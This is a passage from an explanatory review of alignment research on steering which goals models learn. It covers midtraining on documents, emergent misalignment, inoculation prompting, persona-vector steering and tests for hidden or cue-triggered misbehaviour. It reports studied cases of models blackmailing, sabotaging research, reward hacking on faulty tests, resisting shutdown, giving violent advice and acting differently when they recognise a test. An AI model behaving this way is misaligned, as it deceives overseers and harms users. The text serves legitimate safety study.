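| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect extended to scenarios with no matching documents, and much of it remained after further training on conversations and human preferences. After that training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as using them throughout, so a developer can try several versions without restarting pretraining.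 The method lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

However, choosing between two written options is very close to what the documents describe. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents in a more realistic setting. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.) OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents, another copy on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

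On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In most tests based on conversations, the copy with good documents and the copy with bad documents scored about the same, and neither scored below the copy without documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

This is a poor result for steering, because a principal can choose between two targets only if describing one affects the model differently from describing the other. If both kinds of document push the model the same way, the cause must be something they share. OpenAI suggests that both make the whole subject of alignment more prominent to the model. There is a hint of the same thing in Tice and colleagues' results, where the model trained on the bad documents behaved better than the ordinary one after the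 later training.

Anthropic's results with documents are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and texts that discuss Claude's constitution, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Few if any of these documents were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and models that started with the documents stayed ahead of those that didn't.

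Some of these stories are a form of character training, which aims at a whole personality instead of separate rules. About 12,000 of them narrate the inner life of a character who sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. The hope is that a model that learns a few parts of a well-described character will fill in the rest, as a reader can guess how a familiar character would behave in a new chapter. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

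Anthropic's documents describe a named character and its principles, while OpenAI used scenarios about AI systems in general. Anthropic also trained its model on harmlessness after training it on the documents, which may have led the model to use what it had learned. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and no published experiment separates their effects.

### Describing a target without caring about it

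A model might learn to describe a constitution perfectly but act on something else, just as a student can write an excellent essay about a religion without believing in it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this and found that the models that recalled more facts about the constitution also blackmailed less, so the knowledge seems to have influenced their actions somewhat.

But they also found that models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave it a different name. Both findings suggest that the training had partly taught the model about a character called Claude, whom it didn't always play.

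*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers invented a world in which a model acts as a dispatcher, assigning trading crews to voyages. The model can follow a charter, whose rules are based on factors such as a crew's skills and how few voyages it has had this year, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

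The researchers then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the two motives conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. Because the training examples were identical, the descriptions determined which motive each copy followed. This is steering in the full sense, because the researchers chose both targets in advance and reached both.

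It was also fragile. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the opposite motive. The copy with the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. The other copy followed the profit motive 46% of the time, down from 92%. In conversation, however, the first copy could still explain the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before.

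| Examples after the charter documents | Follows the charter | Endorses the charter in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | yes |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | about as often |

The reversal occurs because, once 2% of the examples favour profit, "pick the cheapest crew" fits all of them, while the charter fits only 98%. The robot's early concept of diamond faced the same difficulty when the inspector regularly approved moissanite. The result also shows how strong the effect can be, since 164 examples outweighed a very large amount of text. With unchanged examples, the model followed the charter even as the charter's crew became more expensive, but after the 2% change it abandoned the charter more often as the price rose.

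Baines and colleagues also asked whether a description can teach rules that the fine-tuning examples don't demonstrate. Their documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five. Compared with unrelated documents, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a second invented setting, a programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on.

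Replacing the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning weakened the description's effect further. In one comparison, the charter documents' effect on choices fell from 34% to 8%. A version of the model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

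These experiments use simple one-step decisions, and the researchers ran most versions only once. AI companies may have better methods that they haven't published. Even so, the results show that a model's endorsement of a target isn't good evidence that it pursues the target. Baines and colleagues mention a similar case at Anthropic, where a model that had learned to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but seemed normal in conversation.

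Passing the known tests is also limited evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the blackmail tests and similar tests, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Later training can also remove a behaviour that a description helped to teach. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a model on answers reflecting a written philosophy of impermanence, to make it less concerned with its own survival. Further training on harmless, unrelated data could erase the effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or if the researchers had mixed some of the model's own ordinary answers into the training from the start.

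### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can select a character without describing one, and without meaning to. In work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

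Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues define it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training, and that doesn't come from a loss of ability. A model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't meet the definition if it only gives more bad medical advice.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not the subject or format. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could still misbehave in different ways. Earlier researchers had noticed that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them recommend harmful things. "Misaligned"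 therefore describes several kinds of behavior rather than a single target.

The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly the largest, and another study that found rates well below 1%. A principal can't assume that a larger model will show no effect because a small one shows none.

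The data doesn't need to be harmful. In a follow-up on what they call weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century. Every training answer was a harmless fact, but an assistant that uses those names is more likely to come from that period. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case outside the laboratory, in which a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model more dishonest.

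Ye and colleagues built a program to find many more such datasets. It starts with a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and proposes descriptions of ordinary-looking datasets. Another model writes about 150 questions and answers for each description, and the program fine-tunes a small model on them to see whether the behaviour appears. It then keeps and edits the descriptions that work best. This and three other methods produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours. Many had the same effect on models of other families and sizes.

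Machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets and tried to pick out a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. The program searched for datasets with surprising effects, so people would presumably do better on ordinary data. For a principal, the search matters as much as the forecasts. Ye and colleagues chose a behaviour in advance and found data that produced it, which is steering by trial and error. This was practical because each attempt needed only a short fine-tuning run on a small model. They also counted a dataset as successful once the behaviour clearly exceeded its usual rate, so the result is often a tendency rather than a settled goal.

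Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give an example where predicting a model's behaviour was easier than controlling it. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. They also tried changing the learning schedule to get a better-behaved model from one narrow dataset, but no schedule produced clearly better behaviour while teaching the narrow task equally well.

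### Changing what the data means

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knew from pretraining. Domingues and colleagues note that this explanation is disputed. Other researchers attribute the misalignment to the intentions that the data implies, or to features of the training process, and no one has compared the explanations under the same conditions. But if the data does work as evidence about a character, a developer can change its effect by changing the context.

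Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is careful and not malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, a careful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three examples make the odds even. If the user instead asks for insecure code for a security class, both kinds of assistant might provide it 90% of the time, so no number of examples would change the odds.

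Betley and colleagues' original experiments included an educational control of this kind, in which the insecure code was the same but the user had a legitimate reason to want it. Models trained on this control largely avoided the broad misalignment, although a later study found some misalignment in open models trained this way. The context may not remove all the evidence that the assistant is malicious, since a malicious assistant might still be slightly more willing to help.

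Inoculation prompting, which several groups described in 2025, turns this control into a training method. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. The model learns to behave this way on request, which is less likely to change how it behaves in general. Tice and colleagues list the method among the best current defences against emergent misalignment, and report that their own documents about well-behaved AI systems didn't prevent such misalignment.

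In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking, studying models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training made such a model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. The broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents like those in pretraining to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

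This is some of the most direct evidence that developers can steer what a model learns. The reward favours cheating with or without the new context, so a forecaster who looked only at the reward would predict the same result in both cases. The new context changes the kind of character that the cheating implies. However, the developer has chosen between only two results, a model that cheats but otherwise behaves well and one that cheats and is broadly misaligned. This is much more limited than being able to name any target and get it.

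The opposite trick can make good examples more effective. Kutasov and colleagues generated well-behaved answers to their dilemmas and preceded them with an instruction to "stop at nothing" in pursuit of the model's goals. By itself the instruction makes the model misbehave more, but training on good answers that follow it reduced misbehaviour more than usual. The character explanation fits this case too, because good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when someone was told to behave badly.

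If the unwanted behaviour is still in the weights after inoculation, a user might bring it back by giving an instruction like the one used in training. Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies for emergent misalignment leave a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. The developer also has to know which behaviour to ask for. A developer who knows that the inspector approves moissanite can add "in this exercise, moissanite counts as diamond" to the prompts, and the machine may go on caring about real diamonds elsewhere. But nobody will think to add that sentence if everyone involved believes that moissanite is diamond.

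## Selecting the target by acting on internal representations

People can use ratings and written descriptions to convey only the distinctions they think of. A network trained on enough text about gemstones may represent the difference between diamond and moissanite even if neither the inspector nor the developer has heard of it. A developer who could find the network's representation of diamond and connect it to the system's choices would not have to rely on the inspector to tell the two stones apart.

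### Reading a representation and changing it

When a language model processes text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted sum of these numbers that rises when the concept is present. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations on texts that involve the concept, average them on texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first.

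Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the direction for the concept "diamond" is v = (0.6, 0.8). To read the concept, a researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A probe is a classifier that works from readings like this. To change the concept, the researcher adds a multiple of v while the model runs. Adding 2v gives (4.2, 2.6), whose reading is 4.6, and subtracting 2.6v gives (1.44, −1.08), whose reading is 0.

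A high reading shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The direction may also represent something else that the texts about diamonds often mentioned, such as jewellery shops. Changing the activation is a stronger test, because behaviour will change only if later layers respond to the direction.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies a similar distinction to motivations. Read access is the ability to inspect a system's motivations directly instead of inferring them from behaviour, and write access is the ability to set them directly. He assumes that write access requires read access, since a developer needs to see what they are changing. A developer with read access might still lack write access, for example if they discover that a system is scheming but find no way to make it stop. Read access would still help a principal who steers by trial and error, because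 they could test each attempt better.

Developers have at most crude versions of both kinds of access to current models, and motivations may be harder to read than beliefs. A system needs a fairly ordinary concept of a potato to predict what potatoes do, but no similar requirement keeps its motivations close to human ones.

### Connecting a search to a chosen target

In 2022, Wentworth proposed an ambitious form of write access in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The developer would find the network's concept of the chosen target and the part of the network that searches for plans, then rewire that part to search for plans that achieve the target. He calls this retargeting the search. If it worked, the principal would no longer need to know which training setups lead to which targets, and could choose any target the network can represent, such as diamonds or green buttons.

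For this to work, the network needs a concept close to the intended one. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that such concepts may exist but be very fuzzy. The network also needs a general planning process that accepts different goals, and the developer needs tools that can reliably find both the concept and the planning process. Those tools have to distinguish the system's intentions from its thoughts about other people's intentions. Timing also matters because a system that already has the wrong goal might hide it. Wentworth expects that developers would have to retarget the planning process repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed.

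The principal would still have to choose the target correctly. Wentworth thinks the developer would probably have to build the target out of the network's concepts, not find it there ready-made, and he guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

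Critics commenting on his essay doubt that trained systems have a separate search part. Considering every plan takes far too much computation, so a system may rely mostly on generating a few good ones. Suppose a diamond machine generates ten plans and picks the one with the highest score. If training has made it generate only plans that please the inspector, rewiring the score to count diamonds will select the best of those ten, but the machine will never generate a plan to make diamonds and leave them in a sealed box.

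Another critic expects that training will tend to produce search that is hard to redirect, because specialised systems will outperform general ones by a wide margin. The critic's example is the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves using shortcuts that only help it win. Redirecting it to have as many pawns as possible would require a new way of judging positions, and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

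Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between two points helps in finding a path from any start to any finish. He also describes a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague evidently used the same planning ability for all these goals. A critic answers that something in the colleague decides which goal to take up, and that it's unclear how anyone would replace that part. Wentworth would redirect only the outermost search and leave it free to set its own subgoals, though he admits that a person altered this way would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal human.

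These arguments are analogies and probably apply to different systems. A network that has only pursued one goal gains nothing from keeping that goal replaceable, which supports the critics. A network that follows varied instructions has to take up a new goal with each request, so it is more likely to have something a developer could redirect.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Two methods from 2025 don't need a search part. They are for training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted lesson at once.

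Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues, removes an unwanted concept from a model's activations during training. The developer first fine-tunes the model as usual and finds the main directions in which its activations changed. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then repeats the fine-tuning with the activations along those directions held at zero, so the model has to learn the task without them. Once training is finished, the activations are no longer held at zero.

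Persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. A language model first writes five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the average difference between the resulting activations. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

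The reasoning for adding the unwanted trait during training is the same as for inoculation prompting. As a simplified example, suppose the training answers show a flattery level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5. If the vector supplies the 5, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce flattery, and flattery falls back to 0 when the developer removes the vector. Subtracting 5 during training would backfire, because the weights would have to produce 10 to match the answers, and they would keep producing 10 afterwards.

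*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with others on nine pairings of model and dataset, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one case, the researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports that they had translated into French. They wanted the model to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

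Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best compromises on average. Concept ablation did worse, and penalizing drift from the original model on neutral text did worst. But the margins of error were wide, and the results varied greatly between datasets. The researchers also found the directions for concept ablation differently from Casademunt and colleagues, so this is not an exact test of their method.

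Preventative steering can also work on traits that an instruction doesn't bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model couldn't write on request. The goal was for the model to learn the French but not the cipher. Preventative steering did well on this test and on one with hate speech, where inoculation prompting failed. It did not work on flattery in a model that had only learned to predict text.

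Riché and colleagues also tested their own method, which replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter to show the unwanted trait, freeze it while the model learns from the mixed data, and then discard it. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering did, but it also kept less of the wanted ones. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depends on what the adapter represents. A direct request could still bring out the unwanted trait afterwards.

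There is fairly good evidence that models keep their abilities under preventative steering, which is why Chen and colleagues favoured it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on one question-answering test rose from 42.5% to 48.9% as the vector's strength increased from 1 to 5, for unclear reasons. But *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original work on preventative steering didn't check whether models still refused harmful requests.

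These methods all help a principal choose among lessons already in the data. None can make a system care about diamonds if its training never rewards pursuing them.

### Steering a model away from cheating

A developer can also change activations after training, each time the model runs. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B. They gave it programming tasks with faulty tests that no correct program could pass. The model could cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into its program, or it could submit an honest program that failed.

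Another model labelled the sentences in which Qwen decided to cheat or declined to. The researchers used 24 transcripts to compute a contrast direction pointing from declining towards cheating. They also optimised a second kind of direction to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and the cheating sentences less likely.

They applied the directions in two ways. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while capping changes an activation only when its reading is above a limit. With a limit of 2, capping lowers a reading of 5 to 2 and leaves a reading of 1 unchanged. Each figure in the table comes from 60 attempts. The last column covers versions of the same tasks with correct tests.

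| Method | Cheats | Submits an honest program | Solves the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Contrast direction, strongest cap | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Optimised direction, medium addition | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Cheating fell by a large amount, with no clear loss of ability. The apparent gain in the last row is only four more solved tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance.

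Written rules worked almost as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that rules are fragile, and found that most of the rules' effect disappeared when the user told the model, in one sentence, to disregard them. But they didn't test a steered model with the same sentence, so the result doesn't show that steering is harder to undo.

The researchers then tried the directions on 309 ordinary-language requests that also let the model game a grading rule. They first had to adjust the steering strengths on other examples. Without steering, the model gamed the rule in 42% of cases. Both directions from the programming tasks transferred to these requests, with the contrast direction reducing the rate to 28% and the optimised one to 23%. A new direction, optimised with sentences better suited to these requests, reduced it to 6%, but 11% of the answers were degenerate, compared with 4% without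 steering.

They also had the model write stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. In one, a man's $900 stereo breaks a week after the warranty ends, and he can get a free replacement by claiming that it broke in the post. Averaged over six stories, characters lied 33% of the time without steering, 56% with the strongest steering towards cheating, and 27% with the strongest steering away from it. Steering towards cheating therefore changed the rate of lying much more than steering away from it did.

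Part of this gap may come from the starting point, since a rate of 33% can rise by 67 points but fall by only 33. But steering away also achieved a smaller share of the possible change, a fifth compared with a third for steering towards. In one story, about a job applicant with an exaggerated CV, steering away from cheating raised the rate of lying from 70% to 90%. The stories measure how the model writes characters, so they are weak evidence about its own honesty.

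### When a direction changes behaviour

The contrast direction reduced cheating, but it doesn't represent cheating alone. The model tends to decline to cheat just before it gives up on a task and submits its program, so the sentences the researchers used as examples of declining were also about finishing. Steering away from cheating therefore partly pushes the model to finish. The optimised directions worked at least as well, but a tool that translates directions into words produced mostly numerals, symbols and unrelated words for them. A developer can thus change a behaviour without knowing what the method acts on.

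A direction can also represent the right concept and still fix only part of the problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%, and 41% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Steering it towards honesty raised the honesty score to 79% with one method and 75% with another, well above the original model's score. Yet 24% and 21% of its answers, respectively, were still misaligned, which a principal who measured only honesty would have missed.

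The deeper difficulty is that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Someone who comes to believe it is raining will pick up an umbrella, but only because they care about staying dry. Suppose a machine cares about the inspector's approval and expects diamonds to earn it. Strengthening its diamond direction might make it produce more diamonds, and removing the direction might make it stop. Both results would look like evidence that it cares about diamonds, but it would switch to moissanite if it learned that moissanite pleased her just as well.

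### Choosing what each example teaches

Goodfire wants to use internal representations to correct training while it is running, in a programme it calls intentional design. In its example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech would learn both the maths and the pirate speech. Before each update to the weights, a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the change into features that people or models can label. In the pirate example, these include arithmetic and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". The labelled features amount to a forecast of what a single example will teach, which the developer can act on before the update.

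A developer who saw the forecast could tell the system to learn the maths and leave out the pirate talk. Eventually, a language model with a constitution might make these choices for every training example. Its feedback would then act directly on what the system learns, whereas in Constitutional AI the constitution only affects the training data and the reward.

Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the network learns the pirate behavior another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, and describes the general principle as not fighting the training process. Preventative steering follows this principle by removing the pressure to learn a trait instead of blocking one way of learning it.

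This is a company's plan for its own technology, and most of it doesn't exist yet. Goodfire admits that present techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours, that many representations don't fit the straight directions its tools rely on, and that the meaning of a network's parts drifts during training. Independent evidence is mixed on the two techniques Goodfire names as inspirations, preventative steering and concept ablation. In the comparison by Riché and colleagues, preventative steering did fairly well but concept ablation did not.

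Feedback also corrects only what the instrument measures. A thermostat next to a radiator can hold its reading steady while the rest of the room stays cold. A label such as "pirate talk" is easy to check by reading a few examples, but it is much harder to check whether a feature represents honesty or agreement with the user. If the labels confuse the two, intentional design could efficiently teach the wrong one.

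### Training on an internal measure

Using a probe in training can make the probe less reliable. Suppose a probe measures how strongly a model's activations point in a direction associated with making things up, and training adjusts the weights to lower that measurement. The easiest way to lower it may be to move the activations away from that direction while the model continues to make things up.

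Goodfire tried to prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy reads the trained model's answers, and the probe's score on the copy's activations is used as a reward. Changes to the trained model's activations can't affect the score unless they change what it writes. Goodfire reports that this method reduced false statements and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements when run on the trained model.

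*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites independent work that is consistent with this. A probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when training used its score, as long as training didn't adjust the weights through the probe itself. Other results the paper cites are less reassuring. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks, researchers could fit a new probe that separated cheating from honest code, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. In another experiment, a refitted probe remained accurate but its direction had changed, so a developer who keeps using an old direction may gradually stop tracking the concept.

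Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model also leaves the trained model free to learn which false answers the probe misses. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and a different set for testing. That would catch mistakes specific to the first set, but two tools built from the same labelled examples could both miss the same false answers.

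## Checking which target was learned

A principal who has used any of these methods still has to find out what the trained system pursues. Tools for reading internal representations can't yet settle this, so most of the evidence has to come from watching how the system behaves in carefully chosen situations.

### Building tests for rival targets

The principal can start by listing every target that would have earned about as much reward in training as the intended one. For the diamond machine, the list might include the inspector's approval, the reward itself, and sparkle, since moissanite sparkles more than diamond. The tests should then offer choices that the system would make differently depending on which target it learned.

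| Choice offered to the machine | Wants diamonds | Wants approval | Wants reward | Wants sparkle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a sealed box for nothing, or moissanite on the tray for approval and reward | diamond | moissanite | moissanite | moissanite |
| Glass that the inspector approves without reward, or glass that she rejects but that earns a reward | either | approved glass | rewarded glass | either |
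| Diamond or moissanite that nobody will see or reward | diamond | either | either | moissanite |

The sealed box separates diamonds from all three rivals because making the diamond earns nothing. If the diamond also brought the highest reward, a machine that wants reward would make it too, and repeating the test would not reveal the difference. If the machine fails the sealed-box test, the remaining choices help show what it wants instead, and therefore how to correct it. The remedy is a better inspector if it wants approval, or training cases that include moissanite if it wants sparkle.

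The principal also has to check that the machine is able to make a diamond in the test workshop, because otherwise a machine that lacks the skill will look like one that doesn't care about diamonds. Nobody should reward or penalise what it does there, since a test that feeds back into training stops being independent evidence. The hardest requirement is that the machine believes the box will stay shut. A machine that wants approval has a reason to put a real diamond inside if it expects someone to open the box.

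One correct choice could be luck. Suppose a machine that wants diamonds puts a diamond in the box 95% of the time, and a machine that wants approval does so 5% of the time. Each diamond in the box then multiplies the odds that the machine wants diamonds rather than approval by 19, and three in a row multiply them by 6,859. But this compares only these two goals. A machine that wants to obey the order "make diamonds" would also fill the box, and would stop when someone gave it a different order.

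### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a tester picks situations at random from some collection, and the system would fail in a fraction p of them. The probability that n independent tests produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million decisions.

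The 300 tests have to be independent. If a tester writes ten situations and words each one in 30 ways, and the system treats all the wordings of a situation alike, there are only ten independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

The calculation also applies only to situations in the collection. A tester who picks 300 workshops at random from those in use today learns little about a workshop where the machine could lock the inspector out. Nobody can safely set up the most important cases, in which a system could really seize power, so the tester has to rely on staged versions.

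### Counting hits

These tests evaluate a single trained system, but to measure steerability, a principal has to write down several targets in advance, train toward each with the same method and budget, and count how often the system learns the intended one. The targets need to be varied, because a method that always produces target A, like three of the four setups in the early example, would score perfectly if A were the only target tested. Several runs per target, with different random seeds, would show how much of the result is due to chance. Recording what the system learned in the failed runs would show whether the method fails at random or keeps producing the same proxy.

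The closest published figure is for behaviours, not external targets. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into language models, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 of their main models, built from Llama 3.3 70B, showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a stricter check on 13 AuditBench models, with the smaller Qwen3-14B as the untrained control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the control's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the margin of error. Seven of the 13 models met both criteria, which the researchers had set before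 testing.

That is a hit rate of 54%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 81%. The gap between 54% and 100% comes partly from the choice of model and threshold, so a steerability score means little without its threshold. Seven out of 13 also isn't an estimate for targets in general, because the behaviours were chosen for the benchmark, presumably as ones training could produce, and a model can flatter people without caring about anything outside itself.

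### Misbehaviour behind a cue

A method can also seem to hit its target because the tests leave out the situations where it missed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this with three common remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. Developers can mix the bad examples with harmless ones, train on harmless examples afterwards, or add a context that makes the bad examples acceptable, as inoculation prompting does. All three remedies worked on the usual test questions, but misbehaviour still appeared when the questions were changed to resemble the training data.

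In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The standard test has eight questions, and the researchers collected 100 answers to each. Eight hundred aligned answers would put the failure rate below 0.4% on those questions, but not on questions about fishing trips.

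The researchers found similar gaps with models trained on insecure code. The cue in the first three rows of the table was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
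| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on harmless conversations worked best here, though it didn't remove the effect entirely. In response to the cues, the models wrote bad code and also gave harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to programming, as they do without any remedy.

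Inoculation prompting produced cues that would be hard to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of these gave the name at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction, but nearly 100% of the time with it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led models to give the name at a substantial rate. The results varied greatly between runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt had far fewer accidental triggers.

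The effect shrinks under conditions closer to those at AI companies. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues used only small fine-tuning runs and didn't test reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduces emergent misalignment by 75–90%. The remedies seem worth using, but finding no misalignment on standard questions doesn't show that they have worked in every context.

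A developer can look for such cues by reusing the topics, formats and phrases of the training data in the tests. This is easiest when the developer already knows which examples were bad. Otherwise, there are too many possible cues to test them all.

### When the system recognises a test

Sometimes a model's behaviour depends on evaluation awareness, its ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The test itself is then the cue, and the bound from 300 clean tests applies only to behaviour under test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A system with its own goals may also behave well in training for reasons other than sharing the principal's target.

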